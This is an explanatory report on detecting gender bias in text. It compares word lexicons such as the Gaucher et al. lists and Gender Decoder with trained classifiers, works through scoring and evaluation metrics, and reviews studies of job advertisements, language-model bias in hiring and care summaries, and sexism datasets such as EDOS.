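# Detecting gender bias in text with lexicons and trained classifiers: where each fails and how they are combined

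## What gender bias in text is, and the two ways of detecting it

Gender bias in text is wording that treats people unequally because of their gender. It ranges from open insults to habits that few readers notice, such as calling a male politician by his surname and a female one by her first name. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and complained that researchers often define the bias as only one of its many forms. Two papers on "gender bias" may therefore have measured different things.

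Software detects gender bias in text in two main ways. It can match the text against a lexicon, which is a list of words, word stems or phrases, sometimes with scores. Or it can use a trained classifier, a model that learns from texts people have labelled and then labels new ones. How well either method works depends a good deal on the kind of bias.

### Five things with one name

Gender-coded wording consists of words that don't mention gender but that people associate with stereotypes of men or women. For example, a job advertisement with masculine wording might mention a company's "dominance" of a market rather than its "excellence" in it, or ask for someone to "analyze" markets rather than understand them. These examples come from *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011), which coded over 4,000 job advertisements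 and found that masculine wording was more common in male-dominated fields, while feminine wording did not differ between fields. In its experiments, women found heavily masculine advertisements less appealing, and the results supported a feeling of not belonging as the explanation, rather than doubt about their own skills. Psychologists call the stereotypically masculine traits agentic (assertive, ambitious) and the feminine ones communal (warm, helpful). *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that agentic wording also disadvantages women when a language model matches candidates to jobs, though the effect almost vanished when the model was given the role of job-seeker.

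A stereotyped description attributes a role or trait to someone because of gender, as in "Mary must love dolls because all girls like playing with them." This example comes from *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022), a taxonomy of bias types with labelled examples. The taxonomy separates stereotypes about social roles from stereotypes about behaviour, but the distinction is not sharp. A sentence about a company event being "kid-friendly for all the mothers" appears under social roles in the text and under behaviour in the overview table. Stereotyping can also build up over a whole document without any one sentence standing out. Gaucher and colleagues cite a study of recommendation letters for psychology posts, in which referees described women as more communal and less agentic than men. Candidates whose letters described more communal traits were less likely to get the job.

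Sexist statements demean or restrict people because of their sex, in content or in phrasing. They can be hostile, as in "Women are incompetent at work", or benevolent and friendly-sounding, as in telling someone how smart she is "for a girl". Stańczak and Augenstein point out that measuring whether a text is positive or negative in tone can reveal only the hostile kind. Doughman and Khreich found that almost all the labelled datasets they surveyed covered only sexist statements, so good results for classifiers on those datasets may not carry over to other kinds of bias.

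Exclusionary forms use a gendered word for people of any gender. "Chairman" and "mankind" are exclusionary as single words. The generic "he" is harder to detect, as two sentences from Doughman and Khreich show. "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work" is biased because "his" stands for any programmer, while "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work" has the same occupation and pronoun but is not biased, because "his" refers to John. A writing tool in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) accordingly searches a list for words like "mankind", but for pronouns it first identifies whom each one refers to.

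Unequal description across a collection is a difference in how its texts, taken together, portray men and women. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) analysed about 10 million comments in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*. Commenters used the given name alone in 25.09% of mentions of female politicians and 2.12% of mentions of male ones. For surnames, the rates were 21.90% for women and 69.68% for men. Any bias lies in the difference between these rates, since a single comment that calls a senator by her first name doesn't establish it. Marjanovic and colleagues suggest a lack of respect as a possible cause, but a given name can also distinguish a politician from a better-known namesake, and the rates don't show which motive commenters had.

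The same problem affects medical records. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, examined 1.8 million caregiver notes from a US hospital and found that physicians focused more on women's emotions and more on men's bodily diagnoses. But real patients differ in their illnesses as well as their gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, controlled for this by making a gender-swapped copy of the care notes of 617 older people, so that each pair differed only in gender. Language models then summarised both versions. In the summaries by Google's model Gemma, "disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them about men. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

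### From the single word to the collection

These kinds of bias differ in how much text a program needs to detect them. It can find "chairman" by looking at one word. Gender-coded wording also consists of single words, but its effect depends on the balance of words across a whole advertisement. A program usually needs the whole sentence, and sometimes the sentences around it, to detect a generic "he" or a sexist statement, and it may need the whole document to detect a stereotyped portrait.

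Unequal description can only be detected by comparing texts across a collection. "Mrs. Smith is a wheelchair user" seems unbiased on its own, but the same notes with the gender swapped produced "Mr. Smith is a disabled individual." The words that reveal the bias may also be ones that nobody would think to include in a lexicon. One of the largest differences Rickman found was in the word "text", which occurred 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. This was because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") and a man's by describing the man.

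A common measure for this is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a gender occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(gender, word) = ln [ P(gender, word) / (P(gender) × P(word)) ]

A score of zero means no association. If the two sets of summaries in Rickman's study are treated as equal in size, half of the uses of any neutral word would be in the summaries about men. Those summaries contain 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled", which gives a score of ln(0.947/0.5), or 0.64. The score for "complex" is 0.21. The score for "disabled" is based on only 19 occurrences, so it needs to be reported with a significance test.

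Lexicons and classifiers can still be used here to score each text, so that someone can compare the averages. Marjanovic and colleagues scored positive and negative tone this way, once with a lexicon and once with a classifier, and found negligible differences between male and female politicians both times. They found the large difference in the names used for the politicians, which neither the lexicon nor the classifier measured.

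### How each method turns a text into a score

Take an invented line from a job advertisement: "We need a competitive leader to dominate the market and support a small team."

A lexicon for gender-coded wording has a list of masculine words and a list of feminine words, typically drawn from psychologists' inventories of traits, such as Sandra Bem's from 1974. Compono, a firm that offers a checking tool for job advertisements, uses the lists of Gaucher and colleagues and matches by stem, so "compet*" covers both "competitive" and "competition". The tool rates a difference of one or two words between the two counts as a subtle lean, three to five as coded, and six or more as strongly coded. In the example, "competitive", "leader" and "dominate" are masculine and "support" is feminine, so the difference is two and the sentence has a subtle masculine lean.

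Other lexicons report the percentage of a text's words that fall in each category, instead of a gap. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) uses LIWC, a set of psychological word lists with software that computes these percentages. By that method, the 14-word example is 21% masculine and 7% feminine. Some lexicons instead give each word a score. In one that Stańczak and Augenstein describe, "bride" scores 0.84 on a scale from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine).

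A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as several thousand advertisements that people have marked as masculine-coded or not. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the simplest common version. The program represents each text as a set of features, such as the words it contains, and gives each feature a weight. During training, it compares its predictions with the human labels and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. To score a new text, it adds up the weights of the features present, adds a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).

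Suppose training gives made-up weights of 0.9 for "competitive", 0.4 for "leader", 1.1 for "dominate", −0.6 for "support" and zero for every other word, with a constant of −1.0. Then z is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier labels the text "masculine-coded".

In this simple form, the two methods are alike except in how their weights are set. People chose the lexicon's words and counted each one equally. Training set the classifier's weights and could have given weight to any word in the advertisements. A classifier's features also need not be single words. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, which gives a film review a score of 0.70, uses six features, including counts from two lexicons.

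Neither version handles "Nobody here should dominate a meeting" well, because "dominate" contributes the same amount whatever words surround it. Most newer classifiers start instead from a language model such as BERT, which represents each word based on the words around it, so the same word can have a different effect in different sentences. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task. A large language model can also assign labels from written instructions alone, without training on the task.

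### Scoring the detector

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with gold labels, which are human annotators' judgements of the same texts. Here is an invented test on 1,000 sentences.

| | Gold label: biased | Gold label: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Detector does not flag it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly biased, and recall is the share of truly biased texts that the detector flags. If 100 texts are truly biased and a detector flags 120 texts, including 60 of the biased ones, its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 0.60. A more cautious detector tends to have higher precision and lower recall.

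Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 0.90 here, but a detector that never flags anything would also reach 0.90. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, warn against using accuracy when the target is rare, as biased sentences are in most collections.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.55 for the biased class and 0.94 for the "not biased" class, which is much easier. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Here it is 0.74, compared with 0.47 for the detector that never flags anything.

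Unlike all these figures, AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on where the cut-off lies. It is the probability that the detector scores a random biased text above a random unbiased one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three biased sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two neutral ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the biased sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. A detector with a high AUC can still perform badly if its cut-off is poorly chosen.

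Gold labels are only as good as the agreement behind them. The usual check for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a second annotator replaces the detector in the table, the two annotators agree on 900 of the 1,000 sentences, or 90 per cent. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two annotators' rates for each category and adding the products. Here that gives 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is then 0.096 / 0.196, or 0.49, which is conventionally called "moderate". The conventional bands (0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial) are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that applies them, acknowledges.

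Doughman and Khreich had nine annotators and used Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient for larger groups. They took their alpha of 0.75 as a sign that the data were clear and unambiguous. That seems a little generous, because it leaves some disagreement even on the narrow question of whether a pronoun is generic. Agreement also does not establish construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is said to measure, because annotators can agree closely on a label that misses the bias in question.

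### Four points of comparison

Coverage is how much of the bias in a text a detector can find. A lexicon finds only the words it lists. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which counts gendered words in chatbot answers, states that an answer with no matches is not necessarily gender-neutral. A classifier can respond to wording that nobody listed, but only for the kinds of bias in its labelled examples.

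A method is sensitive to context if its score changes when the meaning of the text changes. A word count gives the sentences about the programmer and John the same score, although their meanings differ. It would also give a sexist remark the same score as a newspaper's quotation of it.

Both lexicons and classifiers need human judgement before they can run. Classifiers have a reputation for needing more, since someone has to label their training texts; Doughman and Khreich needed nine graduate annotators for 700 sentences on generic pronouns alone. Stańczak and Augenstein note that compiling an exhaustive lexicon also takes a lot of resources, because people have to rate the words.

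Lexicons and classifiers also differ in how easily someone can explain their results. If a lexicon rates an advertisement as masculine, the employer can see which words matched and change them. One can also inspect the weights of a simple classifier. A fine-tuned language model's decision depends on millions of weights, so the employer may get a probability without a reason.

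## Building a lexicon from psychological scales and scoring a text with it

The best-known lexicon for gender-coded job advertisements goes back to psychological questionnaires. In 1974 Sandra Bem published the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a list of masculine and feminine traits. The traits came from studies in which participants indicated which ones were desirable for men or for women (Konnikov, Denier and colleagues, 2022, *BIAS Word inventory for work and employment diversity, (in)equality and inclusivity*). People who take the inventory rate how well each trait fits them, from 1 to 7, and get one score for the masculine traits and another for the feminine ones. The Personal Attributes Questionnaire, published the same year by Janet Spence, Robert Helmreich and Joy Stapp, also gives separate masculine and feminine scores.

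### From a questionnaire to a list of stems

Gaucher and colleagues merged five published lists into one that a program can use to count words in a text. The sources were Bem's inventory, two other sets of masculine and feminine traits, and two sets of agentic and communal words. The Personal Attributes Questionnaire is not among them. The merged list has 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. Many are stems marked with an asterisk, such as "ambitio*", which match any word that starts with those letters. Entries without an asterisk, such as "active", match only that exact word.

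Kat Matfield's free website, Gender Decoder, then made the list easy for employers to use. They paste in an advertisement and get back its coded words and an overall verdict. A University of Oregon guide describes the analysis as mainly a count of masculine and feminine words.

A remake called *Gender Decoder for tech job ads* presents its entries as the words that the 2011 research considered coded. But seven of its masculine entries, including "battle", "driven" and "fearless", are not in the published list, and neither are six of its feminine ones, including "collab", "inclusive" and "shar". The 2011 study did not count "driven", so it gives employers no evidence for deleting the word.

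Small details of the matching also affect the score. The published list contains both "dominant" and "domina*", so a program that adds up the hits for each entry will count "dominant" twice, while one that checks each word of the text against the list will count it once. The list also misprints "impulsive" as "implusive", and a program that copies the misprint will miss the correctly spelled word.

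### What a trait loses as a string

People who fill in Bem's inventory rate how well each trait describes them, but matching the same words in an advertisement doesn't show whom they describe. For example, one of the advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues wrote for their experiments contains the line "We boast a competitive compensation package." "Boast" and "competitive" both count as masculine matches, though neither describes the candidate. The count also doesn't reflect the strength of a trait, since "fiercely competitive" and "slightly competitive" each count as one match.

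Cutting an item down to a stem can also change what it refers to. Bem's feminine items include "childlike" and "loves children", which are traits. The stem "child*" in the merged list also matches "childcare" and "early childhood educator", which name the work. On the masculine side, "analy*" matches every mention of a data analyst. Some of the masculine wording in advertisements for programmers and engineers may therefore describe the job itself, and the employer could not easily remove it.

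The feminine stem "respon*" is probably the worst case, because so many advertisements have a section headed "Responsibilities". Both versions of the experimental advertisements have one too, but Gaucher and colleagues report that the masculine versions contained 0.00% feminine words, so they presumably left the headings out of the count. An employer who pastes a whole advertisement into a website is unlikely to remove the headings first.

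Konnikov and colleagues object that lists like these are "one size fits all" and ignore the setting in which employers use the words. They started instead from real advertisements, drawing 160 at random from more than 26 million British and Canadian postings. Four specialists in labour-market inequality read 40 each and marked possible cues. The four then discussed how to sort the words until they agreed, and dropped any root that occurred fewer than 20 times in the whole database. They found cues that no personality inventory would contain, such as "long hours" and "frequent trips", which the researchers link to the exclusion of women from male-dominated fields.

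It also classifies some of the same words differently. "Enthusias*" is masculine in this inventory and feminine in the Gender Decoder remake. "Objective", "persistent" and "responsive" are neutral, although Gaucher and colleagues list "objective" and "persist" as masculine and "respon*" as feminine. Reading real advertisements guards against entries like "flatterable", which came from a personality scale and which few employers are likely to have used. But it replaces the judgement of survey participants with that of four experts, and the disagreements between the lists show how much the classifications depend on who makes them.

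The questionnaires are also about fifty years old, and people now answer them differently. Jean Twenge's 1997 meta-analysis of American student samples found that women's self-ratings on the masculine scales of both inventories had risen since the 1970s. Donnelly and Twenge reported in 2016 that women's scores on Bem's feminine scale had fallen between 1993 and 2012. These findings are a slightly indirect reason to doubt the old norms, because they concern how people describe themselves, and a word can keep its association with men while more women apply it to themselves. Present-day readers would have to be asked about the words to learn whether they still have the associations a detector assumes. The answer may also depend on where those readers live, since *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025) notes that associations with masculinity and femininity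 differ across cultures.

### From matches to a score

Suppose a text has N words, of which m match the masculine list and f match the feminine one. The common scoring rules are:

masculine percentage = 100 × m / N

net count = m − f

masculine share = m / (m + f)

weighted sum = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

In the last formula, c is the number of times an entry occurs and w is its weight. The formula gives the net count when every masculine entry has a weight of 1 and every feminine entry a weight of −1. Other lexicons take their weights from ratings. Konnikov and colleagues mention one by Cryan and colleagues (2020), who had crowd workers score thousands of words for masculinity and femininity.

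Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) uses the percentage rule. Its 2022 version has more than 100 categories, from pronouns and prepositions to power, achievement and family. Researchers can also load their own word list, as Gaucher and colleagues did to score their advertisements. The Gender Decoder remake scores a text by the relative proportion of masculine and feminine words, and Compono's tool uses the net count.

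Two sentences from the experiments of Gaucher and colleagues illustrate the scoring. In the masculine version of an advertisement for a nurse, the hospital writes, "We are determined to deliver superior medical treatment tailored to each individual patient." In the feminine version, it says it is "committed" to offering excellent care that is "sympathetic" to what its patients need. The paper's appendix prints the feminine sentence with care that "considers the best needs" of the patients instead.

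| | Masculine version | Feminine version, main text | Feminine version, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Masculine matches | 3 (determined, superior, individual) | 0 | 0 |
| Feminine matches | 0 | 2 (committed, sympathetic) | 1 (committed) |
| Masculine percentage | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Feminine percentage | 0% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Net count | 3 | −2 | −1 |

The two feminine sentences mean nearly the same thing, but one scores about half as much because the list has "considerate" and not "considers". None of the matched words describes the nurse. The hospital is determined or committed, the treatment is superior, the care is sympathetic, and "individual" refers to the patient.

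A weighted sum would count some of the three masculine words more than others. With made-up weights of 0.5 for "superior", 0.3 for "determined" and 0.1 for "individual", the masculine sentence scores 0.9, and "individual" contributes little. This seems closer to how a reader would interpret the sentence, but someone has to supply the weights.

The choice of scoring rule can change how a text is classified. A 100-word advertisement with three masculine matches and one feminine match has the same net count, 2, as a 600-word advertisement with twelve and ten, so Compono's tool would give both a subtle masculine lean. Masculine matches make up 3% of the words in the short advertisement and 2% in the long one. But the masculine share of all matches is 75% in the short advertisement, which looks clearly masculine, and 55% in the long one, which looks nearly balanced. This share is also unstable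 when matches are rare, since a single masculine match with no feminine ones gives 100%.

Any rule that combines the two lists into one number also loses information. The net count is zero both for an advertisement with no coded words and for one with ten of each kind. Reporting both scores is safer, because an advertisement's score on one list is almost no help in predicting its score on the other. In the two sets of advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues scored, the correlations between the masculine and feminine percentages were only 0.10 and 0.05.

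Zero is not a natural neutral point, either. In the larger set, the average advertisement contained 1.09% masculine words and 0.67% feminine ones. At 300 words, a typical advertisement would have 3.3 masculine and 2.0 feminine matches, a net count of about 1.3, which leans masculine by Compono's rule. The difference may come from how employers write, or from the masculine list having more everyday words, which match more often. Comparing masculine percentages between two groups of advertisements avoids this problem because the same list applies to both.

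### What Gaucher and colleagues found

The first two studies in the 2011 paper make that comparison. For the first, the researchers chose 11 occupations with a large majority of men or women, such as plumber (1% women) and administrative assistant (97%), and collected 493 advertisements from Canada's two leading job sites. Masculine words averaged 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% in those for female-dominated ones, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40). Feminine words averaged 0.57% and 0.67% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

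Eleven occupations might not be representative, so the second study used 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo, from hundreds of employers. It grouped them by the faculty whose students the employer wanted. The pattern was similar, but the effect was smaller. Masculine words made up 1.12% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated faculties and 0.91% in those for female-dominated ones (d = 0.24). Feminine words made up 0.67% and 0.65%, respectively.

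Gaucher and colleagues use this asymmetry to decide between two theories. According to social role theory, people infer the traits a job needs from whoever already does it, so job ads should use more feminine wording in fields full of women, just as they use more masculine wording in fields full of men. According to social dominance theory, institutions protect the position of the dominant group, which predicts masculine wording where men dominate but does not require a matching pattern for women. The lack of a difference in feminine wording fits social dominance theory better. However, this argument assumes that the feminine list is as good a measure as the masculine one. The feminine list includes "respon*" and "support*", which may match so much routine job language that a real difference would be hard to see.

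The other three studies tested how readers respond. The researchers wrote short advertisements for six jobs, each in a masculine and a feminine version. In the first experiment, 43 students read six advertisements each, half of them in masculine wording, and estimated the percentage of workers who were women. The average estimate was 43% after masculine wording and 49% after feminine wording, whatever the job.

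In the second experiment, 63 women and 33 men rated the appeal of the same jobs on a scale from 1 to 7. Women gave the masculine versions 4.16 and the feminine versions 4.50. Men rated the masculine versions higher, at 4.61 against 4.22, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Women also expected to fit in less well at the jobs with masculine wording. When the researchers asked participants what had influenced their impressions, nobody mentioned the wording.

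The third experiment tested whether women found masculine wording less appealing because they doubted their qualifications. Each of 118 women read one advertisement for a real estate agent. They rated the masculine version 3.86 for appeal and 3.71 for belonging, and the feminine version 4.34 and 4.09. Their ratings of their own ability to do the job barely differed, at 4.89 and 4.99. In a statistical model that included both explanations, there was a significant path from wording to appeal through belonging but not through skill.

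These experiments are good evidence that wording can matter, but they compared masculine wording only with feminine wording, never with a neutral version. The results therefore can't show whether masculine words put women off or feminine words attracted them. A tool that recommends deleting masculine words relies on the first explanation.

The masculine versions also contained far more masculine words than real advertisements do, 8.4% on average compared with about 1%, and no feminine words. Gaucher and colleagues reply that a few real advertisements do reach 8%, and that job seekers read dozens or hundreds of advertisements, so small effects could add up. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. As a rough estimate, if the effect in the third experiment came entirely from the masculine words and shrinks in proportion to their number, the gap of 0.27 percentage points between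 the two groups of real advertisements would lower a job's appeal by less than 0.02 on the seven-point scale.

Gaucher and colleagues warn that feminine wording might attract more women but then lead employers to expect warmth from them, which would hurt applicants who come across as assertive. They also did not test which words have the most effect, so weighting every entry equally is a convenience that their experiments don't specifically support.

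### Why a group difference does not classify one advertisement

Tools like the Gender Decoder classify individual advertisements, but the evidence behind the word list is a difference between averages, which is much weaker than the evidence needed to classify a single advertisement.

In a 300-word advertisement, 0.97% is 2.9 masculine words and 0.70% is 2.1, so the typical difference between an advertisement for plumbers or programmers and one for nurses or bookkeepers is less than one word. The variation within each group is much larger. Among advertisements for male-dominated occupations, the standard deviation was 0.81 percentage points, or 2.4 words at this length. A single sentence about "leading" a "competitive" team contains two masculine words, more than the typical difference between the groups.

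The AUC makes this more precise. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.40 this gives 0.61, and for the d of 0.24 in the second study it gives 0.57. These are calculations from the published differences, since Gaucher and colleagues did not test the list as a classifier. The assumptions are also not quite right. The spreads in the first study were unequal, and percentages this close to zero can't follow a normal distribution exactly. Allowing for the unequal spreads still gives 0.61, so the conclusion does not hinge on that part.

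An AUC of 0.61 means that an advertisement for a male-dominated occupation has a higher masculine score than one for a female-dominated occupation only about six times in ten. Under the same assumptions, a tool that flags every advertisement scoring above the average for male-dominated occupations would flag half of the advertisements for those occupations and about a third of the rest.

Even this AUC measures only how well the masculine score predicts whether an advertisement is for a male-dominated or a female-dominated occupation. Employers want to know whether the text itself is biased, and nobody labelled the individual advertisements for that. An advertisement for a nurse can have masculine wording, and one for an engineer can have none. Measuring how well the score predicts human judgements of bias would require gold labels.

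The same score can still be useful on a collection of texts, because averaging removes most of the noise. In the second study, the groups differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but with 3,116 advertisements in one group and 524 in the other, that difference was more than five times its standard error. The researchers could be confident that the groups differed, even though they knew very little about any single advertisement.

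By contrast, the list would separate the texts written for the experiments almost perfectly, because the researchers used it to write them. The masculine versions had 8.4% masculine words and the feminine versions 0.15%. A developer who tests a lexicon on sentences made from its own entries will get excellent results, but they won't show how well it works on ordinary text.

### Lexicon scores on large collections

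Later research has examined whether gender-coded wording affects people outside a student sample. *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?* (Seong and Parker, 2023) replicated and extended the 2011 experiments, focusing on start-ups. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) examined job seekers' behavior and concluded that the effects of wording were negligible.

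Castilla and Rho's first study covered about 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers over two years. The job seekers sent recruiters more than 590,000 inquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. The researchers gave each posting a femininity score using word embeddings and stereotypically masculine and feminine words from earlier studies. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that a posting one standard deviation higher on this score had a 0.3% higher probability of attracting an inquiry from a woman rather than a man. With so many inquiries, even an effect that small was statistically significant.

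The arithmetic above gives some reason to suspect that the lexicon measures wording badly, which would make the measured effect of wording too small. But Castilla and Rho also ran an experiment in which they controlled the wording themselves. They recruited 2,500 job seekers, of whom about 1,500 clicked on a link to learn more about a part-time job as a research assistant. Each person who clicked saw a masculine, feminine or neutral description of the job. The wording had no significant effect on women's probability of applying. A noisy score can't explain that result, though the experiment tested only one part-time position, and everyone who saw the description had already shown some interest.

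The results may differ from those of 2011 because the researchers measured different things. A woman can find an advertisement slightly less appealing and still apply, especially if she needs the work. Both findings could then be true, and a high masculine score would describe the wording fairly without reliably predicting who applies.

In *Language in job advertisements*, Hu, Denier and colleagues scored an even larger set of texts, 28.6 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2023. Their inventory has six parts: explicit references to gender, psychological cues like those listed by Bem and by Gaucher and colleagues, work roles, family responsibilities, diversity policy and diversity culture. They too used word embeddings to count related words as well as the listed ones. They then compared the scores with the share of women in 189 combinations of industry and occupation.

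The link runs both ways, and the researchers tried to separate the two directions. For each extra percentage point of women in a workforce, the psychological cues in its advertisements moved 0.283 points towards the feminine end of a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.163 to 0.403). This agrees with the 2011 finding that wording follows the composition of a field. But because the scale runs from masculine to feminine, it can't show whether the advertisements gained feminine words or lost masculine ones. Gaucher and colleagues used that distinction to choose between theories.

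Surprisingly, a one-point move towards feminine psychological cues lowered the share of women by an estimated 0.260 percentage points (0.016 to 0.505). Taken at face value, this means that an employer who replaced "decisive" with "caring" would end up with a smaller share of women. Family-friendly wording, such as mentions of parental leave and flexible work, raised the share by an estimated 0.313 points (0.037 to 0.589).

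There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. To isolate the effect of wording, Hu and colleagues used the length of each advertisement as an instrument, meaning a variable that should be related to the share of women only through the wording being studied. They used this instrument for all six kinds of wording, one at a time. If longer advertisements contain more of several kinds, length affects the share of women through each of them, and the estimates mix their effects. Both intervals also come close to zero. The finding about family-friendly wording does have a simple explanation, which is that parental leave and flexible hours are features of the job that people want.

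Some recent studies relate lexicon scores to how software treats applicants. *Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements*, a student thesis from Delft, scored nearly 470,000 LinkedIn advertisements for computing jobs with a list of gender-coded words. Most were masculine-coded, though less so after 2018. The thesis then used five simple recommendation programs to match the advertisements to invented male and female CVs, and found only a weak correlation between an applicant's gender and the coding of the recommended jobs.

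*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used the word lists of Gaucher and colleagues to write job postings instead of scoring them. Six small language models rated how well each job suited a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 20 postings with agentic wording and 20 with communal wording. Ratings for women averaged 6.72 for the agentic postings and 7.53 for the communal ones. Ratings for men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant.

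The paper calls this a penalty for women under agentic wording. But women scored only 0.13 below men in the agentic postings and 0.42 above them in the communal ones, so one could equally say that the models favoured women for communal jobs. The effect of the wording is also hard to separate from the effect of the work, because the agentic postings had titles like "Regional Director" and the communal ones had titles like "Patient Care Coordinator". The pattern survived when the researchers removed the titles, but the descriptions still covered different kinds of work.

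*Who Gets the Callback?* uses 332,044 real postings from an Indian government job portal rather than invented ones. For each posting, a language model chose between an equally qualified man and woman, and the researchers related the model's probability of choosing the woman to the posting's LIWC scores. For Meta's Llama 3.1, an increase of one standard deviation in words about communication raised that probability by 1.2 percentage points. The same increase in words about money lowered it by 1.3 points, and in words about power by 0.6 points. These results fit the stereotypes, but the result for politeness does not. More polite wording lowered the probability by 0.7 points, although "polite" is on the feminine list of Gaucher and colleagues. Scores for individual postings must have been very coarse, because the median posting had 65 words and a single word therefore made up 1.5% of it.

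The researchers also used a regression method called Lasso, instead of a ready-made list, to select the words that best predicted Llama's choices. The selected words explained about half of the variation in its choices on postings that the method had not seen. Their weights correlated at only about 0.10 with the gender associations that human employers had shown on another job portal. Llama's choices thus depended heavily on the words in a posting, but a list based on employers' stereotypes would have been a poor guide to which words mattered.

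## Labelling texts and training a classifier on them

A classifier's results depend on what the people who labelled its training texts counted as biased, and on how consistently they did so.

Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), a well-documented example, contains 20,000 English comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a defender of free speech, including far-right speech. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* how they built it for a competition in which teams trained classifiers on the same data. The final ranking for the main task lists 84 systems.

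### Writing the codebook

Labelling starts with a codebook, which defines each label and gives annotators examples and advice on hard cases. The EDOS codebook defines sexist content as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, or their gender combined with another trait such as race. Racist abuse that doesn't target women therefore counts as "not sexist", and so does contempt for men. Annotators flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments as abuse of some other group, so a "not sexist" label doesn't mean a comment is harmless.

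EDOS has three levels of labels. Annotators first decide whether a comment is sexist. They then put each sexist comment in one of four categories: threats, derogation (open insults), animosity (subtler sexism, including backhanded compliments) and prejudiced discussion (denying or justifying discrimination). The third level divides these categories into 11 narrower types, such as threats of harm and condescending explanations.

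Other projects use the word "sexist" differently. EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) is a yearly competition that began in 2021. Its annotators answer "yes" if a tweet is sexist, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour, according to the guidelines printed in *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023). One of the "yes" examples is a complaint about sexism: "As usual, the woman was the one quitting her job for the family's welfare". Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an error when a classifier flags a comment that objects to sexism. A moderator who used EXIST's yes-or-no labels to delete posts would delete many complaints from women, which is why EXIST has a second task that separates direct sexism from reports and criticism.

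A text that contains a stereotype isn't necessarily sexist either. Chiril, Benamara and Moriceau (2021), in *Be nice to your wife! The restaurants are closed*, give the example of a tweet announcing that the days of "football is not for girls" are over. Because of such cases, they labelled stereotypes separately from sexism in a set of 9,282 French tweets.

Kirk and colleagues drafted their categories from earlier research and revised them after reading comments from the dataset. Other researchers have taken their codebook from psychologists' scales of sexism.

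### Finding enough biased texts

Biased texts are usually rare, so random sampling wastes most of the labelling. If a share p of texts is biased, the number of random texts needed for k biased ones is, on average,

N = k / p

If 5% of texts are biased, finding 1,000 biased examples requires labelling about 20,000 random texts, and if 1% are biased, it requires about 100,000. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abusive content could make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online posts, and sexism is only part of that. Even at 1%, finding the 4,854 sexist comments in EDOS by random sampling would have required labelling about 485,000 comments.

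The researchers therefore looked where sexism was likely. The Reddit comments came from 24 forums associated with groups such as incels and men's rights activists. The researchers selected from these comments and the Gab posts by six methods, which used keywords, scores from classifiers (including one they had trained) or both. As a result, 24% of the dataset is sexist. That makes training easier, but the figure can't be used to estimate how common sexism is on either site.

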